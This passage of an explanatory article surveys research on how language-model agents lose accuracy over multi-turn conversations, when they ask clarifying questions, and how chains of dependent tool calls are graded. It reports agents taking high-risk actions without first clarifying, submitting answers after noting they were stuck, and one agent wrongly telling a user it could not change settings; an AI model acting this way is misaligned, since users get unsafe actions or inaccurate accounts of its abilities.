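| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on complete requests, but the four scores behind it average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss, so in the recovered cases the models were able to do the tasks and the conversations contained the necessary information. A plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 54.7%, and the memory system Mem0 raised it to 56.5%, so condensing or storing the conversation isn't enough by itself.

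But the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the mediator both states the user's intent clearly and hides the assistant's earlier replies. One of its rules is to ignore what the AI said. If a model's old wrong answers were the whole problem, as Laban and colleagues' account suggests, hiding them would also improve performance.

The bulleted lists in the original experiment also give the model the user's information without its own earlier replies. Models kept about 95% of their scores with those lists, and no mediator was needed to interpret the user. The argument that training can't help is weaker still, because it assumes that the conversation leaves out part of the user's intent, but by the last turn of these conversations the user has said everything.

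Another result from Laban and colleagues separates the two effects better. They let a conversation run and then added a final message repeating every shard. GPT-4o scored 59.1% without that message, 76.6% with it, and 90.9% when the same shards came as a list with no conversation before it. The intent was equally explicit in the last two cases, so most of the remaining 14 points probably come from the earlier conversation. Tack and colleagues found a similar gap on database queries with task switches. Restating the correct current intent at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below its single-turn 80%.

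Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how a model's old replies affect its performance. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." The average score rose by only 2.7 points because large gains and losses canceled out. Scores on API calls rose by 22.3 points, while scores on code fell by 13.3. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the replacement turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. Models can build on a draft program, so deleting all of their previous work is a poor general remedy. Filler text as long as the original replies had almost the same effect as the single word, so the shorter conversation doesn't explain the change.

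Models sometimes lose track of what the user wants, as Liu and colleagues argue. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state the current intent, it was right 98% of the time after two reveals and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches. Training can reduce the problem. Fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning on math requests that change during the conversation raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 64% to 76% on such conversations without lowering its single-turn score.

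### Conversations that wander

Users also change the subject, make small talk and mention other people's plans. Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, paired about 100 single-turn requests with longer conversations for each of three tasks. The match is looser than in the sharding experiments because the longer versions add distractions and corrections. The accuracies below pool nine models:

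| Task | Single turn | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every answer to five sentences | 76.4% | 39.6% |
| Choose the right tool from six | 99.9% | 76.3% |
| Extract the date, time and party size of a booking | 98.1% | 92.4% |

The tool result is the most relevant to agents, and it varied widely between models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 100% to 99%, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 100% to 47%. Accuracy also depended on how many different tools the conversation involved, at 98% with two, 64% with five and 71% with six. In one error, the model chose the stock tool again when a user who had asked for a share price then asked for the weather in Paris. GPT-4o did much worse at remembering an instruction from the start of the conversation. It kept to a five-sentence limit in 96% of single-turn cases and 63% of conversations.

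At least one published label in the booking task seems to be wrong. A user asks for a table at 7 pm, mentions that a friend booked for 6 pm, and then changes the number of people. Myung lists 7 pm as the model's error and 6 pm as the correct answer. The two columns may just be swapped, but the small drop on this task deserves some caution.

### Is the gap closing?

The performance gap is closing slowly on average, and very unevenly. Laban's team repeated the sharding experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Li and colleagues, using the same set of instructions, measured a loss of 19.3 points for GPT-4o, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 13.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. In Handa and Azad's document search tests, Gemma-4-31B lost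 0.7 points on average, but its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

The most detailed recent results come from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. Their test, Intent-Eval, delivers 414 of the sharded tasks in several ways. The user may simply reveal the pieces, ask two extra questions that change nothing, or propose a change and then accept or reject it. In the lock example, a rejected change would be "Should we make it eleven to twelve? No, leave it." The table averages the results for the four newest models from major developers, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, in percent:

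| Area | One message | Split over turns | With extra questions | Change accepted | Change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 97.5 | 93.8 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 88.3 |
| Math | 96.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| Database queries | 95.1 | 40.9 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 35.7 |
| API calls | 93.5 | 41.8 | 38.2 | 39.2 | 40.6 |

Splitting a coding task over several messages now does little harm, at least when the user doesn't digress or change the request. Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% when the user asked two extra questions about the function's name, even though the name stayed the same. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99% on code split over several messages but 44% when the user changed the function's name.

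A change that the user proposes and then rejects should have no effect, but it lowered accuracy by 8.1 points across all eight models in the main results, compared with simply splitting the task. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points even when the user proposed and rejected the change in a single message. In about 60% of the new errors after a rejection, the final answer contained the rejected value. In tests of four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for four neutral clarifications.

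The figures for API calls look far worse than those for code, but part of that gap may come from the grading. Chen and colleagues score only the final response, and the API tasks ask for several calls at once. In one task, the user wants the areas of three triangular gardens. A model might sensibly write the calls for the first two gardens when the user mentions them, and only the third call at the end. The grader would fail this because the last response lacks two of the calls. An agent connected to real tools should work this way, since repeating a call could book a flight or make a payment twice.

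Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits several odd results. In Intent-Eval, Llama-3.1-8B scores highest on split API tasks, at 55.8%, though it is the oldest and weakest of the eight models. Replacing old replies with "Acknowledged" helped most on API calls, which is expected if a model that no longer sees its earlier calls writes all of them again at the end. Liu and colleagues' mediator, which also hides those calls, also helped most there, by 40 to 46 points.

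Five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on the split version of the database-query task, although they come from different developers and vary in size. This suggests that most models fail on the same conversations, either because of how the user reveals the pieces or because of what the grader requires in the last message. The conversations do seem to contain the necessary information, since extra training raised one of the five, Gemma-4-26B, from 42% to 64%.

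The size of the loss depends on the experiment, even with the same model and source tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of about 30 points across the four areas of Intent-Eval, but 13.7 points across six areas in Li and colleagues' study. Those six include the four in Intent-Eval, and even if the whole loss had come from those four, it would average only about 21 points across them.

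## How can a test tell whether an agent asks the right question at the right time?

A grader built for one exchange either fails an agent for asking a clarifying question instead of acting or accepts any question. In the second case, an agent could answer "Let Tom in tomorrow" with "What is Tom's surname?" and pass, even though it should have asked for the start and end times that the lock needs.

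Interactive tests can make the same mistakes. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play users of different ages and backgrounds, who requested 74 browser tasks in their own words. Some users asked to see a draft before the agent sent anything. When an agent stopped at the draft as asked, the checker recorded a failure because no message had been sent. On tasks that change something on a website, agents scored lower than they had on the original instruction in 343 cases, and 138 of those were cases where the agent had stopped as the user asked.

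*EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with the opposite problem, for agents that see through a user's smart glasses. In its ambiguous tasks, the agent's first question gets the same prepared reply whatever the agent asks. The researchers acknowledge that this measures whether an agent seeks clarification, not how well it words the question.

To judge an agent's question properly, a tester needs to know what the agent would have done without the answer and whether the answer improved the result.

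### What is an answer worth?

Decision theorists call the expected benefit of learning something before acting its value of information. An agent should ask when that value is greater than the cost of interrupting the user. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gets a detail right without asking, $r$ the probability that it gets the detail right after asking, $L$ the loss if it gets the detail wrong, and $c$ the cost of the question. The agent should ask if

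$$(r - p)\,L > c.$$

Suppose an agent told to "let Tom in tomorrow" would guess suitable hours 60% of the time. A wrong guess leaves Tom outside a locked door and wastes 30 minutes of the user's time, while answering a question takes one minute. If the agent always uses the answer correctly, asking saves an average of $(1 - 0.6) \times 30 = 12$ minutes and takes one, so the agent should ask. Now suppose the agent also has to choose how Tom's name appears on the guest list. It guesses acceptably 95% of the time, and a correction takes two minutes. Asking would save an average of $(1 - 0.95) \times 2 = 0.1$ minutes and still take one, so the agent should choose without asking.

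In practice $r$ is below 1, because agents can misread or ignore an answer. An agent that mishandles one answer in four gains only 4.5 minutes from asking about Tom's hours. If the extra exchange confuses the agent so much that $r$ falls below $p$, the question does harm even when the user doesn't mind the interruption.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure this difference directly. They stop an agent at some point in a conversation and run it onward several times, in some runs after asking about a particular detail and in others without that question. The user's hidden goal is the same in every run. The value of asking about detail $z$ after conversation history $h$ is

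$$g(h, z) = Q(h, z) - V(h),$$

where $Q$ is the expected result after asking and $V$ is the expected result if the agent simply continues. An agent that continues can still ask its own questions later, so $g$ measures only what this question adds. Any cost that the test assigns to an interaction is already part of the result.

A question can reveal a lot about the user and still have no value. In one of their examples, an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking for the user's favorite airline yields information but can't settle the choice, whereas asking for an arrival deadline can. In their mathematical version, an agent earns a reward for predicting a fair coin flip, and it can learn either the result of the flip or an unrelated number drawn from a long list. The number carries more information in the technical sense, but the agent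 would still be right only half the time, while learning the result would make it right every time.

The distinction also mattered in training. Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and used different signals to choose which questions it practiced. Choosing by estimated value raised average scores in all six settings compared with choosing without guidance. Choosing by information gain helped in four settings, but lowered success by 3.3 points in airline customer service and 2.0 points in telecom support. Informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

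To measure $g$, a tester has to return the agent to exactly the same point in the conversation, with the same hidden goal. A simulation allows this, but a conversation with a real customer can happen only once.

### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent can apply this rule only if it notices that a detail is missing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice, using 150 programming tasks and 150 database queries. Human experts put three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task. In 42% of the blockers, a necessary detail is missing, as when a user wants to count "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about countries in the Middle East, which people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a query about schools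 in northern California that names schools in the south.

Agents usually have to start work before they can see these gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of blockers by asking when it had access to the databases, but 11% when it had only the task text. A test that lets the agent ask only at the start would miss most of these gaps.

The agent asks questions through a tool, which uses a language model to compare each question with the list of blockers and returns either the missing information or the words "irrelevant question." The researchers kept a task only if agents almost never solved it without this tool and at least one model solved it reliably when given all the missing information. These checks make it hard to pass a task by guessing.

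Their main score, Ask-F1, combines precision and recall. Precision, $P$, is the share of the agent's questions that concern a blocker. Recall, $R$, is the share of blockers that those questions resolve. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Then $P = 4/50 = 0.08$, $R = 4/5 = 0.8$, and

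$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.8}{0.08 + 0.8} \approx 0.145.$$

An ordinary average would give 0.44, which is too high for an agent that asks its user 50 questions. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 0.8. Both agents would still fail the task, because the fifth blocker remains.

The results, in percent, count a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded:

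| Model and task type | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
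| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

(The paper's text gives the best results with questions as 38% and 12%, slightly different from the 39.3% and 9.4% in its table.)

The four models, which all have successors by now, solved at least two-thirds of the tasks when they had full information. When they had to ask for part of it, they solved few programming tasks and well under half of the database queries. The two GPT models asked too few questions. On database queries, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved far more blockers than they did, but nearly two-thirds of its questions didn't address a blocker.

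Ask-F1 is a poor substitute for checking whether the task succeeded. On programming tasks, Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four but solved the most tasks, although its lead over Gemini was only about six tasks. The score also treats all blockers as equally important and all questions as equally burdensome, so it doesn't distinguish between Tom's hours and the spelling of his name.

The formula leaves another loophole, because a repeated question about the same blocker still counts as relevant and so doesn't lower precision. Trinh and colleagues closed this loophole in a related score they used as a training reward. It added 0.3 for each question about a blocker, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final amount for the share of blockers found. After training on 120 tasks of one type, Qwen3-32B improved in precision and recall on new tasks of that type. It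 also improved on the other type, though by less, so the skill is at least partly general.

Some agents recognized that they were missing information and still didn't ask. In 45% of its failures in one category, Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models were more often confidently wrong. On database queries, 73% to 93% of their tool-use failures were calls to the right tool with wrong values. Better detection of missing information might help the GPT models, but Opus also needs to act on the gaps it detects.

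### Which gaps need a question?

In this test, the agent has to ask about every missing detail. Ordinary requests also leave out details that an agent can safely look up or guess, and a fair test should include those too. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to create both kinds of gap by removing information from complete instructions.

A language model first marks the pieces of an instruction that it could take out, and sorts them into four groups:

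- The goal is what the agent should produce. "Write the summary" leaves out what the summary is for and how long it should be.
- A constraint is a rule or limit, such as the budget for "a reasonable flight."
- An input is the data or tool to use, such as the location of "the latest dataset."
- Context is background knowledge, such as which people "the team" includes.

The model also rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for importance (how badly the agent needs it) and for guessability (how easily the agent could guess it). A piece's priority is $\text{importance} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$, so an essential detail that the agent might guess scores $1 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.5$. The method then deletes the piece or replaces it with something vague. Vague wording can be harder for the agent than a deletion, because a phrase such as "the file" encourages the agent to assume it knows which file the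 user means.

The ratings are only predictions, so the researchers run agents on each shortened instruction and classify the gap by the results. If every run fails, the gap is outcome-critical. If some runs succeed and the outcomes vary, it is divergent. If all runs succeed, it is benign, because the agents could work out the missing detail. Sometimes removing a detail creates a different but clear task, as when "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users." The researchers discard these cases because the agent has no reason to ask.

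Observing runs is better than asking a model whether a request sounds ambiguous, but how a gap is classified still depends on the agent and the number of runs. An agent that guesses correctly one time in five will fail three runs in a row about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), making a divergent gap look outcome-critical.

The finished set contains 285 incomplete instructions from three existing tests. MCP-Atlas has short tasks with real tools, TheAgentCompany has office work at a simulated software company, and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real code. On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask questions raised the success of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 points each, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs, although 20 of the 100 gaps were benign, meaning that agents had managed without the missing detail. Even if all its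 runs without a question fell on benign gaps, it must have asked in at least 85% of the runs with such gaps.

Pu and colleagues also varied the apparent cost of an interruption. They told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, the results were:

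| What the agent knew about the user | Questions asked | Gain in task progress, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing added | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 |

The agent sensibly asked fewer questions when interruptions were more disruptive. The table also roughly shows how quickly extra questions lose their value. Moving from the busy executive to the ordinary prompt added 62 questions and 6.6 points, or about 0.11 points per question. Moving on to the waiting user added 80 questions but only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 per question. Whether those last questions were worthwhile depends on the value of the user's time, which a success rate doesn't measure.

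### Asking before a risky action

The order of events matters as well, since a question about Tom's hours comes too late if the agent has already opened the door for the whole day. *Drift-Bench* checks the order, using requests with four kinds of fault:

| Fault | What is wrong | An example with the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The words don't reveal the goal | "Tom's coming tomorrow, can you sort out the door?" |
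| Premise | The user assumes something false | "Extend Tom's access by an hour," when Tom has no access |
| Parameter | A value is missing or buried in distracting details | "Let Tom in tomorrow" |
| Expression | The wording has more than one reading | "Let him in after the other one leaves" |

Each agent attempts the faulty requests with and without permission to ask. The clarification gain is the average difference over a set of tasks $T$:

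$$G = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left( M_{\text{clar}}(t) - M_{\text{noclar}}(t) \right),$$

where $M$ is 1 if the agent completes task $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent completes six of ten tasks with questions and four without, the gain is 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

A second measure, the safe action rate, covers tasks that involve high-risk tools. A task scores 1 if the agent clarifies effectively before its first high-risk call, or never makes such a call, and 0 otherwise. With $t_{\text{clar}}$ as the time of the first effective clarification and $t_{\text{hr}}$ as the time of the first high-risk call,

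$$\text{SAR}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_{\text{hr}} \geq t_{\text{clar}} \text{ or the agent makes no high-risk call,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The safe action rate is the average of these scores. An agent that refused all work would score perfectly, so the rate means little without the success rate.

On operating-system and database tasks, the agents scored nearly 60% on faults of intention but only about 29% on false premises and faulty parameters. In more than 70% of those cases they took a high-risk action without clarifying first. This is worrying because a missing parameter is one of the easier gaps to notice, and the agents had a tool for asking about it.

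Agents did better on these tasks when they were allowed to ask the user questions. They could inspect files and tables and connect the user's answer to what they found. By my calculation from the paper's table, the average gain across the seven models was 19.8 points for parameter faults, 14.8 for expression faults, 8.9 for intention faults and 8.4 for false premises. GPT-5.2's figures need caution because the paper reports its success rate on parameter faults without questions as 46.3% in one table and 22.0% in another. The other six models also gained on every kind of fault.

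Allowing agents to ask questions lowered their success when they used outside services whose inner workings they couldn't inspect. The drop was 25.1 points for expression faults. The paper calls this a clarification paradox and attributes it to the agents' behavior. After switching to conversation, some agents wrote tool calls in the wrong format, although they had used the same tools correctly before. Others took an ordinary technical error as a sign that the request was hopeless and gave up.

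In terms of the decision rule, $r$ had fallen below $p$. The faults had also done less damage in this setting, so the answers had less to repair. Expression faults lowered the agents' success rates by an average of 12.6% of their original values, compared with 45.5% on the operating-system and database tasks, and Qwen3 did better with the faulty wording (75.3%) than with the clear one (68.6%). The two settings also differ in their tasks and call formats, so the experiment doesn't establish that the services' opacity caused the harm.

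### How long does an answer stay useful?

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies timing separately from an agent's ability to notice gaps. The researchers gave agents 84 of the incomplete instructions from Pu and colleagues and did not let them ask questions. Instead, they supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model needed with the full instruction. They also ran agents that had the full instruction from the start and agents that never received the detail, for a total of over 6,000 runs.

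The researchers expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits itself to a course of action. For a missing detail of type $d$, they write

$$\text{VOI}_d(t) \leq \text{VOI}_d(0)\,\bigl(1 - C_d(t)\bigr),$$

where $\text{VOI}_d(t)$ is the value of the answer at time $t$ and $C_d(t)$ is the agent's commitment, from 0 to 1. If knowing the goal is worth 40 percentage points at the start and the agent is half committed, the answer can now add at most 20.

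The idea is sensible, but the definition of commitment is flawed. Gulati and colleagues define it as the share of actions so far that depend on the missing detail. If the missing detail is the goal and the first action depends on it, commitment is already 1 and the bound makes the answer worthless from then on, which their own results contradict. Commitment makes more sense as the share of the whole task that the agent can no longer change. The bound also assumes that agents can't undo their actions, which is true of a sent email but not of most edits to code.

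The table shows the share of cases that an agent solved in at least one of three runs. Each case is one instruction attempted by one model.

| Missing detail | Cases | Full instruction | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 18 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 28 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
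| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The clearest result is for MCP-Atlas tasks with a missing goal. Supplying the goal 10% of the way through a run restored almost all of the lost success, but by 70% the benefit was gone. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes at the first action, or the second in the longest tasks. An agent should therefore settle the goal before starting.

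This result comes from only 18 cases, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is a change from 14 solved cases to nine. The cases also overlap, because up to four models attempted the same instruction.

The MCP-Atlas figures give little support to Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that supplying a missing input helps until about halfway through a run, longer than supplying a missing goal does. Agents scored 0.36 when they received the input 30% or 50% of the way through and 0.33 when they never received it, a difference of about one case. By 30% of the run, supplying either a goal or an input had lost roughly three-quarters of the benefit it had at 10%. The conclusion is still plausible, because agents can often find a missing input by exploring.

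The abstract makes the stronger claim that any type of clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since agents given a missing constraint at 90% of the run had a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 when they never received it. Late goals and inputs also helped. The body of the paper acknowledges the benefit for constraints. Some of these tasks took only one action with full information, so all five points for supplying the clarification fell at the same moment, which makes the late results look better. Chance also affected the results, since agents that received a missing input at 10% did better than agents with the full instruction.

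TheAgentCompany adds little, because agents solved at most 29% of its cases even with the full instruction. It does show another drawback of late answers, which can waste work even when the agent recovers. The share of earlier actions that a fully informed run would not have included rose from zero when the answer came at the 10% point to 21.7% at the 90% point, though some of that exploration may have been useful.

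### Do agents that ask more do better?

Published asking rates vary so much that a single figure for a model is nearly meaningless. Pu and colleagues and Gulati and colleagues both recorded how often three models asked when a request was incomplete, in percent of runs:

| Model | MCP-Atlas, Pu | SWE-Bench Pro, Pu | TheAgentCompany, Pu | TheAgentCompany, Gulati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 81 | 87 | 52 |
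| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 11 | 79 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

The models rank in a fairly stable order across studies, but how often each one asks varies. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of runs in one study of TheAgentCompany and 23% in the other, which used a smaller selection of its tasks. Every request in these tests was also deliberately left incomplete, whereas real users send an unknown mixture of complete and incomplete requests, so the rates can't tell us how often deployed agents ask.

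In the 300 sessions where Gulati and colleagues allowed questions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a run on average, and Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%. Both are late for a question about the goal. GPT-5.2 asked in more than twice as many sessions as Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in 3% of them, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the extra questions did harm.

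A better test varies how much one model asks. Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting in their browser tasks. On requests in the users' own words, average completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, so the compulsory question didn't help. On complete instructions for actions on a website, success fell from 0.583 to 0.472, or from 21 to 17 of the 36 tasks. The simulated user had answered the unnecessary questions by adding conditions that weren't in the instructions, and the agent followed them. Real users might not invent conditions so readily.

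Poorly targeted questions explain part of the disappointing result. When the nine models in the main experiment could choose whether to ask, they asked 609 questions, and only 24% of those concerned a requirement the user had left out. Better questions would also have helped only to a limited extent. Among the cases where an agent did worse than on the original instruction, 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9% of these cases, the agent attempted what the user asked for and still got something wrong.

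An asking rate also doesn't measure judgment. Suppose half of all requests are incomplete, and two agents each ask in half of their runs. If one asks about every incomplete request and the other about every complete one, their asking rates are identical, even though the first agent is always right and the second always wrong. A test that mixes complete requests with incomplete ones, as Feng and colleagues do, can score whether the agent was right to ask.

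On a test called IN3, Huang and colleagues separately score whether an agent chooses correctly between asking and proceeding, and how much of the missing information it obtains. Their trained model chose correctly 84.0% of the time but recovered only 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On another set of incomplete requests, it gave correct final answers to 48.4% but resolved every missing point in only 34.9%. A model with 8 billion parameters answered more of those requests correctly than one with 4 billion, but resolved every missing point in fewer of them.

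## How should a chain of dependent tool calls be graded?

After the user says that Tom is coming from ten to eleven, the agent still has to pass those hours and Tom's identifier to the right calls, in an order that works. Tool calls are dependent if a later one needs the output of an earlier one. A grader for such a chain has to decide how much weight to give the sequence of calls relative to the final result.

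### Dependence by value and by state

The guest identifier makes GrantGuestAccess depend on AddGuest by value. A call can also depend on a state, meaning that it works only if some setting is already right, even though the setting isn't one of its parameters. Suppose the lock accepts new access rights only while remote access is on, and a function called SetRemoteAccess controls that setting. The chain then looks like this:

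```
AddGuest("Tom") ------ identifier G-417 ------+

|
user's answer -------- 10:00 to 11:00 --------+--> GrantGuestAccess

|
SetRemoteAccess(on) -- remote access is on ---+
```

AddGuest and SetRemoteAccess can come in either order, but GrantGuestAccess has to come last.

An agent can see from the parameter guest_ids that it needs an identifier. Remote access isn't in the parameter list, so the agent has to know about it already or learn about it from an error. Lu and colleagues built many of their phone tools around settings of this kind. Sending a text message fails if cellular service is off, and the agent can't turn cellular service on while the phone is in low battery mode. To send one text, an agent may have to turn off low battery mode, turn on cellular service, and then try the message again.

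Some agents give up partway through a chain. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, studied memory systems that suggest an agent's next tool. In one of their runs, the agent tried to turn on location services and got an error message citing low battery mode. It told the user that it couldn't change the phone's settings, although it had a tool for turning off low battery mode and the memory system had just suggested that tool.

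### How an early error spreads

If an agent makes each call correctly with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it completes a chain of $n$ calls without an error with probability

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^n.$$

An agent that gets 95% of calls right would complete 90% of two-call chains, 77% of five-call chains, 60% of ten-call chains and 36% of twenty-call chains.

Real steps aren't independent, partly because a wrong value carries over into later calls. In another run from Hwang and colleagues, a user asked how many days were left until Christmas. The agent looked up the current date, which was in September 2026, but then searched for Christmas 2024 and told the user that 622 days were left, when that Christmas was more than 600 days in the past. The subtraction was fine and no tool returned an error, so nothing after the wrong year gave the agent a reason to stop.

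Other kinds of dependence make long chains succeed more often than the formula predicts. Errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks. If an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 90% of calls right on the other half, its average accuracy per call is 95%, but it completes 67% of ten-call chains rather than the 60% the formula gives.

Agents can also notice and repair errors. If an agent repairs a share $q$ of its errors before they do damage, the chance that a step ends up right rises to $p + (1-p)q$. With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.8$, this chance is 0.99, and the agent completes 90% of ten-call chains. Some errors can't be repaired, such as a payment to the wrong person.

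*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from errors by making tools fail on purpose. At the highest setting, each call had a 60% chance of being disrupted, made up of a 42% chance of an error message and an 18% chance of a delay of a few seconds. An agent that never retried would get through five calls without an error only about 7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 still solved 56.5% of the general tasks in all three of its runs, compared with 70.8% without the deliberate failures. Across the three models in this experiment, the share of tasks solved at least once hardly changed, but the share solved in all three runs fell by up to 24 points.

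Agents evidently recover well from errors that a tool reports. The wrong Christmas produced no error message, and this experiment gives no evidence about mistakes of that kind.

### How well do agents handle chained calls?

An early and discouraging answer came from Alkhouli and colleagues, who sorted their recorded conversations by how many calls the agent had to make before replying to the user. The table gives the best score among 11 models:

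| Calls in the chain | Chains | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 52.6% | Nova Pro |
| 2 | 46 | 21.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 3 | 25 | 17.7% | Nova Pro |
| 4 or more | 22 | 0% | none |

They concluded that performance on chained calls was severely limited. But errors could not spread from one recorded item to the next, and a chain's score is the product of the scores for its calls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 45.4% on single calls, and $0.454^2$ is 20.6%, close to its actual score on pairs. Most of the drop from single calls to pairs is therefore expected when a model has to get two hard calls right instead of one.

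The zeros are harder to explain this way. If every chain in the last row had exactly four calls, the 11 models' single-call success rates would predict about eight completed chains in their 242 combined attempts. They completed none, so the long chains probably contain harder calls or expected answers that are difficult to match.

Those models date from 2024. More recent results come mainly from the multi-turn part of *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, which has 800 scripted conversations over eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Agents score much lower on it than on the leaderboard's isolated calls. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a model that scored 88.0% on one set of isolated calls and 21.9% on the multi-turn part, and *Agent-Reflex* (2026) warns that an agent can score almost perfectly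 on isolated calls and still fail the multi-turn part.

In October 2026, Hwang and colleagues published scores for nine open-weight models with 2 to 120 billion parameters. Without a memory system, the models completed between 13% and 57% of 160 multi-turn conversations from the leaderboard. The same models scored between 0.42 and 0.73 on the phone test from Lu and colleagues, which gives partial credit. GPT-5.1 scored 0.70 on that test.

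Hwang and colleagues told three of the models the correct next tool at every turn, then classified the errors in the 138 scenarios that still failed. In 81, the agent was wrong about whether to call a tool, and in 59 of those it failed to make a call it should have made. The agent used the wrong arguments in another 44, called a tool before its prerequisites in 7, and chose the wrong tool in 6.

The count of 7 understates how often dependence causes failures. The agents had already been given the next tool, which made ordering the calls much easier. Failures caused by dependence can also be counted as other errors. If an agent gave up after an error about low battery mode, that would probably count as a missing call. The invented year in the Christmas example counted as a wrong argument, although the agent had just looked up the date it needed.

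Prompting can at least partly prevent models from giving up. A single instruction to keep trying the available tools raised all three models' scores by 0.03 to 0.07, with almost no extra calls to the language model.

When Liu and Han (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in *Asking Earns Nothing*, it completed 34.0% of the 800 leaderboard conversations. Open models with 27 and 9 billion parameters did better. This strange result is largely due to the leaderboard's grader.

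### Four ways to grade the same run

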